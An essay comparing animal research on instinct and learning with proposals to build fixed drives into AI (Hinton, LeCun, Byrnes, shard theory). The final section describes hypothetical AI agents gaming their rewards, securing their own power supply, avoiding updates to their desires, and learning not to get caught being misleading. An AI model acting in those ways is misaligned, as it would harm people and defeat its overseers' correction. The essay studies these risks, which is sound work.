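Erofeeva's dogs failed a test of this kind, which showed that training had not erased their defensive reaction. Their steady pulse and breathing show how completely the reaction had disappeared, but not whether it would return. In a later lecture, Pavlov says the experimenters applied the current to more and more places on the skin. At first the dogs still treated it as a signal for food. Then the food reaction suddenly collapsed and the violent defensive reaction returned, even to weak currents.

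Kuo's kittens are harder to classify. Those raised with rats stayed peaceful even after watching other cats kill, which is some evidence that they had no hidden, fully formed killing response. But if the response never developed, learning can't have erased it, and Kuo had no way to check whether the kittens still had an underlying readiness to kill.

The trained mice in the study by Mederos and colleagues could still flee, since they did so when the researchers silenced the vLGN. It is less certain that the silencing worked by lifting a learned inhibition. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior by the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus* (2021) reports that suppressing the same region in mice without this training made them flee from faint discs about 82% of the time, compared with 37% for untreated mice, and spend more time in the shelter. Silencing the vLGN seems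 to make mice more fearful whether or not they have been trained, so some of the trained mice's flight may have been unrelated to their training. Mederos and colleagues recognise this and report more selective experiments, in which they destroyed only the vLGN neurons that receive input from the higher visual areas. Because they did this before training, the experiments show that mice need these neurons to learn but leave open what would happen if a trained mouse lost them.

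### An instinct that did not come back

The best evidence for something closer to erasure comes from Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses to a visual looming stimulus*, who used the same kind of expanding disc and then applied the standard tests for a hidden response. They showed mice dozens of discs a day for six days in an arena with no shelter, and nothing bad followed. At the start, the mice froze or ran for shelter. By the end, they froze and ran no more often after the disc appeared than before it, while mice that had spent the same time in the arena without seeing discs were still afraid.

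The researchers then tried to bring the fear back. They tested some of the mice in a different room, with other smells, floors and wall patterns, and the mice stayed calm. Others, tested three weeks later, were still much less fearful than at the beginning. A foot shock given without the disc did not restore the fear either. Learned fears commonly return under such conditions, so in this respect extinction was more durable for the innate fear than for learned ones.

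One session pairing the expanding disc with a shock restored part of the response. The next day the mice froze when they saw the disc, though they did not run to the shelter. Other mice received the same treatment with a disc that darkened without growing, which had never frightened them, and they learned no fear of it. Conway and colleagues conclude that some memory of the original fear had survived and made the expanding disc easier to fear again. Mice reared up at the darkening disc when they first saw it, so they had noticed it, though it may have been less striking than the expanding one.

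The brain recordings suggest that the mice had learned a new fear with the help of a memory of the old one, rather than regained the old instinct. The superior colliculus and periaqueductal grey responded strongly to the disc at first, much less after the six days, and remained mostly quiet even when the mice had begun to freeze again. The restored freezing depended on cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that had been active when the mice first saw the disc. Silencing these cells had not affected the original fear, but it abolished the restored one.

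This does not prove that the original response was gone, because the vLGN inhibits the superior colliculus, and strong, lasting inhibition would also keep the colliculus quiet. A useful next experiment would be to silence the vLGN in mice trained by this longer method. If they ran for shelter, the response had been suppressed and the usual tests had missed it. If they did not, the case for erasure would be much stronger.

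### A need that overturned a lesson

All of these experiments changed an animal's behaviour while its basic needs stayed roughly the same, but Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed the need. Whenever a certain lever slid out of the wall, their rats got a squirt of water, about three times as salty as the sea, straight into the mouth. The rats found it disgusting and soon learned to turn away when the lever appeared. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

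After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state that laboratory rats on ordinary food never experience. The next day they presented the lever without the salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They had only ever found such strong salt unpleasant, so they could not have learned that it would now be good. The rats were no more attracted than before to a second lever, which signalled sugar water, and still showed almost no interest in a third, which signalled nothing, so a general increase in excitement can't explain the change.

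Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

The rats appear to have learned what the salt lever predicted, while their bodies' current need determined what that prediction was worth. Their avoidance of the lever reversed immediately, even though they retained what they had learned. If training had simply given the lever a bad value, they would have had to taste the salt again before that value could improve. Robinson and Berridge allow that earlier practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a lever as attractive, but that would not explain why the change was specific to the salt lever.

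This result is limited evidence against the claim that learning remakes instinct. Dozens of unpleasant experiences with salt left the rats' appetite for it intact, but the training had never really opposed that appetite. The rats learned that strong salt is nasty when they have enough sodium, which remained true. The experiment shows more about how badly behaviour in one bodily state can predict behaviour in another than about whether a drive can resist training. Erofeeva's dogs, for instance, accepted a shock because it signalled food, and they might have been much less calm about it on a full stomach.

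Experience may sometimes alter a drive itself. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, confirmed that rats prefer mildly salty water to plain water. They then gave rats only much saltier water to drink for a day, and the rats' taste for salt declined. A day of dehydration or of very salty food did not have this effect, so neither thirst nor salt in the diet seems enough to explain it. However, the rats might have learned to dislike the taste while keeping the appetite for salt that a sodium shortage would trigger, as the rats that had avoided the lever did.

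### Response, trigger or drive

Training changed how Erofeeva's dogs responded to a shock, which still worked as a signal but now produced feeding behaviour instead of defence. It did not change their hunger, which the method depended on. In Kuo's kittens, upbringing changed the trigger, determining whether rats, or only some kinds of rat, would provoke an attack. Nothing in his results suggests that upbringing reduced the kittens' hunger or their general interest in prey.

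In the experiments by Mederos and colleagues, mice still detected the disc after they had stopped fleeing from it. In mice that learned more slowly, with the shelter open, many vLGN neurons came to respond more strongly to the disc. Learning changed the response by suppressing the pathway that produces flight. In the experiment by Conway and colleagues, six days of harmless discs seem to have weakened the disc as a trigger more deeply, because the midbrain stopped responding strongly to it. These mice learned to freeze again after one session of shocks, which shows that they had not lost the capacity for fear.

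The salt lever shows the reverse, a drive changing the response to a learned trigger. The only plausible example of experience changing a drive is the rats that drank very salty water for a day, and a learned dislike of the taste could explain even that result. There is therefore strong evidence that learning can change innate responses and what triggers them, but only weak evidence that it can change the needs behind them.

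## The case that instinct and learning compete for control

Some researchers think that an animal's innate and learned tendencies both stay active after training, and that its behaviour depends on how strong each one is at the time. Much of the evidence comes from pigeons in a simple arrangement where the bird loses its food if it makes an innate response, so experimenters can count how often each tendency prevails.

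### Pecking at a light

In the 1960s, researchers usually trained pigeons by shaping until each bird pecked a key, a small disc on the wall with a light behind it. Brown and Jenkins (1968) tested whether they could skip this step. They lit the key for several seconds and then gave the bird grain from a feeder below it, whatever the bird had done. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and that most first did so between trials 20 and 40. Brown and Jenkins called this autoshaping.

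Accidental reward, Skinner's explanation for his superstitious pigeons, can't account for a bird's first peck, because there was no earlier peck for the food to reward. Pigeons also did not reliably start pecking if the grain came before the light, or if light and grain came at unrelated times. Later pecks are harder to interpret, because food soon follows each one and may be rewarding them. Researchers address this with an omission schedule, in which responding cancels the reward. Sheffield had already tried one with dogs that salivated at a signal for food. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating over 800 trials, although she lost the food whenever she did.

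### When a peck cancels the food

Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-maintenance in the pigeon*, put pigeons on an omission schedule. A key lit up for six seconds, and grain followed if the bird did not peck the key. A peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. All ten birds trained under this rule from their first trial began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds, which had first learned to peck when pecking did not cancel the grain, pecked slightly less under the new rule but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

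Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether pigeons learn that their pecks cancel grain. They gave eight pigeons two kinds of trial. A peck at a red key cancelled the grain, while a peck at a white key made no difference. Grain came as often on white trials as the bird was earning it on red ones. All eight pecked much more at the white key, and they preferred it when both keys lit up together. When the researchers swapped the colours, the birds' behaviour shifted too. The pigeons had therefore learned that pecking cancelled the grain, and this reduced their pecking but did not end it.

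Williams and Williams also tried lighting a second, harmless key beside the one that cancelled the food when pecked. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that the birds came to prefer the harmless key, and soon switched when the experimenters swapped the keys without warning. The pigeons seem to have found it much easier to learn where to peck than to stop pecking.

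Another possibility is that the birds pecked to turn off the light. Whenever a bird held back, the light went out just as food arrived, so the light's going out might have become rewarding in itself. Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, kept the light on until the birds had finished eating, which should have made its going out unwelcome. The two pigeons that could still turn off the light by pecking pecked on about half of the trials, and the two that could not pecked on about two-thirds. This is good evidence against the explanation for these birds, but there were only four of them, and other researchers have found pigeons that stopped pecking once they could no longer turn off the light.

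The pull also seems specific to food. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one key colour signalled food and another signalled a shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was coming. The pigeons pecked at the food colour and lost the food, but did not peck at the shock colour, even though a peck would have prevented the shock. If pigeons pecked at any light that signalled something important, they would have pecked at the shock colour too.

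### Twelve pigeons that stopped

Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, got a very different result. Some of their 12 pigeons first had 14–16 sessions in which food followed the light whatever they did, some had 168–237 such sessions, and others had 4–10 sessions of instrumental training. The birds then spent 17–27 sessions on an omission schedule. Pecking almost disappeared under all three conditions, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. The curve they fitted to the decline levelled off close to the rate expected of pigeons never trained to peck.

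In the 2006 experiment the light stayed on for a fixed time even if the bird pecked, whereas in the original one a peck turned it off. This difference might matter, but the light also stayed on for a fixed time for two of Schwartz's birds, and they were his most persistent peckers. The fixed duration is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds themselves differed. Their model combines a planning system, which learns what each action leads to, with a reactive system, which attaches value to objects and draws the bird towards the valuable ones. When the reactive system had a weight of 0.9, simulated pigeons kept pecking and lost almost half their food, like most of the birds in the 1969 experiment. At 0.2, they stopped after a few exploratory pecks, like the birds in the 2006 experiment. At the higher weight, the model also reproduced the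 move to the harmless key, because food followed that key more reliably than the one that cancelled food when pecked.

Differences between birds could therefore explain the conflict, but the simulations are weak evidence that they do. Lesaint and colleagues tuned the model's parameters by hand and tried to reproduce only the general pattern of the results. They had no separate measurement of any bird's weight.

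The idea has some independent support. One of the pigeons in the 1969 experiment collected more than 90% of its food, so both kinds of bird can occur in the same laboratory. Rats also vary a great deal. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled results from 1,878 rats trained with a lever that slid into the chamber before food arrived. After five sessions, some rats went straight to the lever and others to the food cup. On average, rats with a clear preference made only their preferred response on more than 80% of trials.

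Ordinary variation among pigeons would still not explain the difference between the two flocks. If half of all pigeons were persistent peckers, a random sample of 12 would contain none only about once in 4,000 times. Something else would have to make the flocks differ, and Lesaint and colleagues mention breeding, housing and earlier training as possible causes. A better test would classify pigeons by how they behave when the food is free, and then put the same birds on an omission schedule.

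Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, came close to this with rats that were already attracted to the lever. When pressing the lever cancelled the food, the rats' presses fell about as much as in ordinary extinction. Video showed a difference that the lever's automatic counter had missed. During extinction the rats lost interest in the lever altogether, but on the omission schedule many kept biting and sniffing it even as they pressed it less. Some of the pigeons that stopped pecking in 2006 may likewise have kept approaching the light, though this is only a guess.

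### A model of the competition

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, modelled the competition with reinforcement learning. On each trial, the model bird either withholds its peck, which earns 1 unit of food, or pecks, which earns 0. It learns the value of each action and also *v*, the average reward it can expect when the light comes on. After each trial, it moves the relevant estimates part of the way towards the reward it received. With a learning rate of 0.2, for example, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward and falls to 0.4 after no reward.

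A bird that used only the two learned action values would do very well. These values approach 1 for withholding and 0 for pecking. The model multiplies the difference between them by *m*, which sets how consistently the bird picks the better option, and converts the result into a probability of withholding with the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). This function equals one half when *x* is zero and approaches 1 when *x* is large and 0 when *x* is very negative. Since the difference approaches 1, the probability of withholding approaches σ(*m*). With *m* = 5, the bird would withhold on more than 99% of trials.

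Dayan and colleagues then add a built-in pull towards pecking. They make the pull equal to *v*, because pigeons peck at things that predict food, and a light that predicts more food should attract them more. A weight *w*, between 0 and 1, divides control between the two influences. The learned preference counts for 1 − *w* and the pull counts for *w*. Once the bird has learned what each action earns, its probability of withholding is

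*p* = σ(*m*[(1 − *w*) − *wv*]).

The bird gets food only when it withholds. If its behaviour settles down, its average reward must therefore equal its probability of withholding, which means that *v* = *p*. Substituting *p* for *v* gives

*p* = σ(*m*[(1 − *w*) − *wp*]).

The right-hand side falls as *p* rises, so only one value of *p* can satisfy the equation for any given *m* and *w*. The table shows that value for three weights, first with *m* = 5 and then for a bird that almost always follows the stronger influence.

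| Weight of the built-in pull (*w*) | Share of trials withheld, *m* = 5 | Share of trials withheld, very large *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | almost 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | about 0.25 |

With a weight of 0.2, the pull barely affects the bird's behavior. At 0.8, the bird loses its food by pecking on 62% of trials, even though it has learned that pecking earns nothing. The result for a weight of two-thirds does not depend on *m*. If the bird withholds its peck half the time, the term in square brackets is 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 0, and the sigmoid of zero is one half.

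### Why success feeds the unwanted response

Suppose the bird with a weight of 0.8 withholds its pecks for a long run of trials. It gets food every time, so *v* rises towards 1. The term in brackets becomes 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, and the probability of withholding on the next trial drops to σ(−3), about 5%. The bird now pecks almost every time and gets hardly any food. As *v* falls towards zero, the pull fades, and the probability of withholding climbs towards σ(1), about 73%. The bird then gets more food, which strengthens the pull again.

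When the bird withholds pecks, the light becomes a better signal of food and attracts more pecks. Those pecks then weaken the signal, so the model settles on a compromise. Even if *w* were 1 and the learned preference had no influence, the bird would still withhold on about 24% of trials with *m* = 5. Real birds may swing back and forth around such a balance. Schwartz noted that pecking in the 1969 experiment did come and go in this way.

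The equation also implies that bigger rewards can make the problem worse. If each portion of food is worth twice as much, both the learned preference and the pull double, which has the same effect as doubling *m*. This helps the bird to withhold if the pull's weight is below two-thirds, but makes it peck more if the weight is above two-thirds. Making an animal hungrier should do the same if hunger raises the value of food. This may be why the Brelands' pigs rooted more when their trainers fed them less, but only if the pull had a high weight in the pigs, which nobody measured.

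Dayan and colleagues assume that the innate and learned systems value the same food but have different ways of getting it, so in their account the bird doesn't want to peck more than it wants to eat. The innate system has only a few rigid actions, mainly approach, which work well in most natural settings. When approach is the right action, the two systems cooperate and learning is faster. For example, pigeons learn to peck reliably in less time under autoshaping than under a procedure that gives them food only when they peck. But an animal can fail at a seemingly easy task if approach is the wrong action. Hershberger found in 1986 that chicks could not learn to run away from food when that was the only way to reach it.

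Dayan and colleagues also simulated an animal in a maze that already knew the way to food. They then turned on a light, which the animal had learned to associate with food, in another part of the maze. At low weights the animal mostly kept to its route. At medium weights its path depended on where it started, and at high weights it went to the light first from almost any starting point. The simulation extends the idea from a single choice to a sequence of choices, though Dayan and colleagues gave the animal its knowledge of the maze rather than modeling how it learned.

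### Why drift might come late

The equation does not explain why the Brelands' pigs worked well for weeks before they began to root their coins. In the model, the instinctive pull and the learned preference grow over the same trials, and the balance between them soon stops changing.

Dayan and colleagues conjecture that trained behaviour breaks down late because control shifts from planning to habit. An animal that plans works out what each action will lead to, so it can foresee that playing with a coin will delay its food. An animal acting out of habit relies instead on values stored from past experience. Planning should dominate early in training, because it makes better use of limited experience, and habit should take over later. If innate responses interfere more with habits than with plans, a trained behaviour could begin to fail just as it becomes habitual.

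They proposed, but did not run, a test of this in animals with damage to parts of the frontal cortex or the striatum, a region deep in the brain, because such damage can shift the balance between planning and habit. If the conjecture is right, keeping a pig in the planning stage should prevent much of the rooting, whereas it should do little under the simpler explanation that each banked coin made coins a better signal of food.

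### An account with one learning system

Enquist and colleagues describe a rival model in which a single learning process produces all the behaviour and instinct biases that process. The model animal learns a value for each behaviour in each situation. It also learns a value for each situation, so a place or sight that leads to food becomes rewarding. This lets the animal learn long sequences of behaviour backwards from the reward. It chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to e^(β*V*), where *V* is the behaviour's learned value and β sets how strongly value affects the choice.

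Evolution could bias this process by giving a behaviour a high starting value or a larger β than other behaviours. Enquist and colleagues use the example of a cheetah, which usually does better by waiting than by attacking as soon as it sees prey. Either bias would make a young cheetah wait more often, and so help it discover that waiting works better. In one simulation, the animal could take a reward of 1 immediately or wait for a reward of 5. It gradually learned to wait, which shows that a model with only one learning system can learn to hold back.

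An omission schedule should eliminate the effect of both kinds of bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded peck removes a tenth of the remaining starting value, so only about 12% is left after 20 pecks. Learning does not change a larger β, but β multiplies the learned value of pecking, so it has no effect once that value has fallen to zero. A pigeon with only these biases should therefore end up pecking no more than it would without them. The model fits the 12 pigeons that stopped, but it does not easily explain the birds that went on pecking for over 1,000 trials.

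A modeller could rescue the account by adding a further bias towards pecking whenever something predicts food. Enquist and colleagues already allow similar innate reactions, such as an animal becoming more aggressive when a reward fails to arrive. But this would bring back the separate pull that Dayan and colleagues assume, and it would then be hard to tell the two accounts apart using behaviour alone.

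The way pigeons peck gives some reason to treat instinct and learning as two separate influences. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that pigeons make short pecks and long ones. Birds made short pecks at the start of training whatever the procedure, and rewards did not affect how often they made them. Rewards did affect the number of long pecks. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and that long ones depend on their consequences. Anyone using a model with only one value for pecking would have to treat these as two separate behaviours, and would still need to explain why learning affects only the long pecks.

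### When people have to do nothing

People have similar trouble holding back to get a reward. Researchers measure this with go/no-go tasks, in which a person has to press a key for some signals and do nothing for others. *Protocol for a randomized trial* (2026), the plan for a study of depression treatments, describes a version with pictures of robots. When a robot enters a scanner, the player has 1.5 seconds to press the space bar or leave it alone. A blue light means the player will win either 10 points or 1, and a yellow light means they will lose either 1 or 10. The player must learn by trial and error which robots require a press. The correct response brings the better result 80% of the time.

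Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012), in *Go and No-Go Learning in Reward and Punishment*, used a task with the same four combinations of action and outcome. People learned to act for a reward more easily than they learned to do nothing for one. To avoid a loss, they found it easier to do nothing. A purely instrumental learner would find all four combinations equally easy, since the correct response brought the same benefit whether it was a press or not. The results make sense if the prospect of reward encourages action and the prospect of loss discourages it.

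People can learn despite the bias. In the sham-stimulation session of *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (2026), participants pressed more often for the signals that required it. They also pressed more often when they could win than when they could only avoid losing. In the statistical analysis, the required response had about three times as large an effect as the prospect of winning or losing. Participants mostly did what they had learned, but a smaller innate bias still affected their choices.

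Practice within a session does not necessarily reduce such a bias. In *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population* (2025), people pressed more when a reward would come immediately than when it would come later. This helped them when pressing was correct and hurt them when it was not, and the effect stayed about the same throughout the task. The largest group of participants had this bias, but many had none or the opposite one. One session is far shorter than the weeks over which the Brelands' pigs changed, so the finding does not show whether long practice would remove the bias.

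The size of the bias may also depend on a person's mental health. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025) cites studies that found larger biases in people exposed to trauma and smaller ones in people with depression. This fits the suggestion that individual pigeons weight their innate responses differently, although a difference between groups doesn't show what caused it.

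Researchers disagree about whether the bias affects only people's choices or also what they learn. In the model by Dayan and colleagues, the bird learns the correct value of each action, and the innate pull interferes when the bird chooses. But people might also learn more from rewards that follow an action and less from punishments that follow doing nothing. The bias would then become part of the learned values and remain even if someone later removed the innate pull.

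*Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026) compared models with response and learning biases and found that the best one had only a response bias. Earlier experiments had found a learning bias, and most of them used a version of the task with separate left and right responses, which better distinguishes the two biases. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (2026) also suggests that learning is involved. After a go/no-go task, participants saw pairs of its signals and chose the one they thought more likely to bring a reward. They favoured signals that had required action, by more than their actual winnings could explain.

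Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability Governs the Balance Between Pavlovian and Instrumental Action Selection*, proposed that the weight of the innate bias depends on how much control people estimate they have over rewards. When rewards seem to arrive whatever a person does, there is little to learn about which action is best, so the innate bias gets more weight relative to learned values. In their experiments, people were more biased towards acting when they had less control. Dayan and colleagues had allowed for something like this in 2006, when they wrote that *w* might change with experience of how well innate responses work.

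A changing weight could explain why 12 pigeons eventually stopped pecking. While the food was free, they had no control over it, so innate pecking should have had a high weight. On the omission schedule, pecking determined whether they got food, so the weight should have fallen. This explanation works less well for the ten birds that Williams and Williams put on an omission schedule from the first trial. They could control their food from the start, yet all of them began to peck and nine kept pecking.

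## Proposals to build drives into AI, and the argument over whether they would hold

Evolution shaped the drives of pigs and pigeons before trainers worked with them, but AI developers could choose a system's drives. Some well-known researchers want to give future systems a built-in concern for people that later learning would not remove. Critics doubt that anyone knows how to specify such a drive, or that a system would end up wanting what the drive rewards.

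### Maternal instincts and hardwired objectives

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI maternal instincts towards people. As Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, Hinton expects any smart AI agent to quickly adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he doubts that people can stay safe by trying to dominate such systems. He proposes maternal instincts because a baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

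Hinton also expects the instinct to last, saying that most superintelligent AI mothers would not want to get rid of it "because they don't want us to die." This argument works only if the system already cares about people, and about the right things for them, by the time it can change itself. Hinton described what the instinct should achieve but not how to build it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, which was to hardwire AI systems so that they could act only towards objectives people give them, within guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, the two essential guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, and there would also be many simple ones, such as not running people over. LeCun compared the guardrails to instincts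 or drives in animals and humans.

LeCun took the same position in 2026 against Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, who has argued that advanced AI should be more like a predictive model. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes LeCun calling language models intrinsically unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants systems built so that they must pursue their goals and obey their guardrails. This is a stronger promise than Hinton's, because LeCun's AI would be unable to act against its guardrails, while Hinton's could perhaps drop its instinct but would choose to keep it.

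### How LeCun's design would choose an action

LeCun (2022) set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that proposes future research and does not test a finished system. The drives are in a cost module, which computes a number that measures the agent's discomfort. One part of this module, the intrinsic cost, scores a real or imagined situation by fixed rules. A robot's intrinsic cost might be high when something hits it hard or its battery is nearly empty, and low when people nearby are happy.

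The other part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost. The agent's memory stores each situation with the time and the intrinsic cost. In training, the critic gets a past situation, *s*(τ), and tries to predict the intrinsic cost a time δ later. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error,

‖IC(*s*(τ + δ)) − TC(*s*(τ))‖²,

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, for "trainable cost", is the critic's prediction. A robot that often ran out of power after passing a charger could learn to treat passing one as costly, even while its battery was still fairly full.

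The agent then plans by trying to minimise both costs together:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts the situations that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the intrinsic and predicted costs of those situations.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the process until it has a low-cost plan.
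6. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

LeCun proposes building drives into AI and leaving most responses to learning, because a programmed behaviour may fail when conditions change, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. But he insists that neither learning nor outside modification must be able to alter the intrinsic cost, which encodes the drives, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors."

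### What the fixed part leaves open

An unchangeable intrinsic cost does not by itself give the agent unchangeable priorities. Both the intrinsic cost and the critic consist of several terms, and the total cost is a weighted sum,

*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ TCⱼ(*s*).

A module called the configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, so that the agent can concentrate on different goals at different times. Suppose a delivery robot has one fixed term for battery use and another for driving fast near people. A short route through a crowd has a penalty of 2 for battery use and 6 for danger, while a longer route has a penalty of 5 for battery use and none for danger. With both weights at 1, the robot takes the longer route, because 5 is less than 8. If the configurator cuts the weight on danger to a third, the short route's total falls to 4 and the robot drives through the crowd, even though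 the rule that measures danger hasn't changed.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists building and training the configurator among the design's unsolved problems. An engineer could fix the guardrails' weights and let the configurator change only the other weights, but the guardrails would then be less flexible in unforeseen situations.

Planning is slow and occupies the only world model LeCun's agent has, so the agent also trains a separate policy to copy the planner's choices. This policy then picks actions without using the world model or the costs. If the plans were safe, these learned habits will probably be safe in similar situations, but the guardrails cannot stop a habit from producing an unsafe action in a new one. Dayan and colleagues suspected that the Brelands' pigs began to fail as habit took over from planning. LeCun's agent could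 have trouble at the same stage, though its habits would bypass the built-in drives rather than give way to them.

### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, agrees with LeCun that future AI may work much like a brain and that its built-in rewards will matter a great deal. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), a revised chapter of his introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs start out useless and gradually become useful with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains species-specific instincts, such as how to vomit, when to get goosebumps and what to find rewarding.

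The steering part can produce behaviour directly, and it also sends rewards that train the learning part. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and a person gets one for gaining status, so similar learning algorithms produce very different animals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis of the research. Its writer had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised cost functions into the brain.

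Byrnes uses the example of a mouse running from an expanding shadow to explain why the steering part needs its own senses. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, so they cannot connect those neurons to the circuits for running. The steering part instead has its own detector in the superior colliculus. It also has no direct access to learned ideas such as debt or popularity, because genes cannot specify which neurons will represent them.

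The experiments in which mice stopped fleeing suggest that experience can also change how circuits outside the cortex control an innate response. This is compatible with Byrnes's division, because he says only that the steering part does not learn from scratch, so it could still change with experience. A programmer could make an AI's reward rules much more rigid than an animal's.

Byrnes thinks that some drives, probably including curiosity, are necessary for general intelligence, but that kindness is not. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. If he is right, intelligence alone would not make AI kind, and somebody would have to work out how human social drives operate and persuade developers to include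 them. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, which announces the revised series, still describes reward design as an unsolved problem.

### How desires can part from a fixed reward

LeCun's paper devotes only a few phrases to how an intrinsic cost would produce empathy. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, tries to fill in the details. In his version, people rate frames of a robot's video for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers train a network to predict a combined score, freeze its weights and place it inside the intrinsic cost.

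An agent with this drive might score highly by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also discover that films of happy people raise its score, and then that odd textures in the films raise it further. Freezing the network would keep it as its developers made it, but would also preserve its errors, which the agent could find.

Even a perfect intrinsic cost might not be enough, because the agent also relies on the critic's predictions of future cost. The critic learns from past experience, and a capable agent might consider inventing a technology unlike anything in that experience. Because the planner searches for the lowest predicted cost, it will tend to find plans whose cost the critic underestimates. The agent can therefore pursue something that the intrinsic cost would rate badly, even though the intrinsic cost itself has not changed.

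One reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost would take its input from the perception module rather than from raw video. Byrnes agrees that this might ease the first problem, but points out that the module's internal representations change as it learns, so the fixed cost would apply the same rule to signals whose meaning had changed. A mouse's detector for expanding shadows partly avoids this because it has its own path from the eyes, but it is much harder to see how a detector for human welfare could.

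Byrnes also expects some of LeCun's other drives to conflict with the kind ones. A robot with a strong aversion to a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, regardless of what people want. Humans also have both selfish and kind drives, and they sometimes act on the selfish ones instead.

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, uses "sculpting" to mean the process by which rewards keep changing an agent's desires. Over-sculpting occurs when this continues until the desires closely fit the reward, including its errors. If the reward depends on human approval, for example, the agent could learn to get approval by kidnapping people's families.

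Developers could stop the updates earlier, but the agent would then have to apply unfinished desires to new situations, a problem Byrnes calls under-sculpting. An agent taught to value human flourishing, for example, would have to decide whether an unfamiliar technology counted as flourishing. A person can keep checking such a case against their social instincts, which the agent might not have. The agent's desires could also depend heavily on which experiences it happened to have first.

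An agent can also prevent the updates itself. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. His brain might find nicotine very rewarding, but as long as he avoids it, that reward cannot create a desire for it. The drive persists without controlling his behaviour, so knowing that a drive is intact is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

Stopping early works best if the intended lesson is simpler than the unwanted one, so that the system learns it first. Byrnes doubts that the intended lesson is generally simpler. "Don't be misleading" may be no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", and he suspects that an agent would learn the second rule first, because it can learn that rule directly from other people's annoyance.

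A commenter on the essay thinks it overstates the importance of innate drives. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude can already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from text and later training, and people get much of their morality from culture. For most of history, few people objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. This is good evidence that social instincts are not enough to produce wide moral concern, but weaker evidence that a system can do without them, because a system might reason well about kindness without being motivated by it.

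### Shard theory

*Shard Theory*, a series of essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), focuses on learned values. If a toddler drinks some juice and likes it, the reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the juice. After many such experiences, the child has a "juice shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active when juice seems available and favours plans for getting it. A person has many shards, which compete or combine when they favour different plans.

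On the view put forward in essays such as *Reward is not the optimization target*, a child who drinks juice comes to want juice rather than the reward signal it produced in the child's brain. A built-in reward still matters because it determines which habits and desires develop, but a system may later avoid the experiences that would bring its desires into line with that reward.

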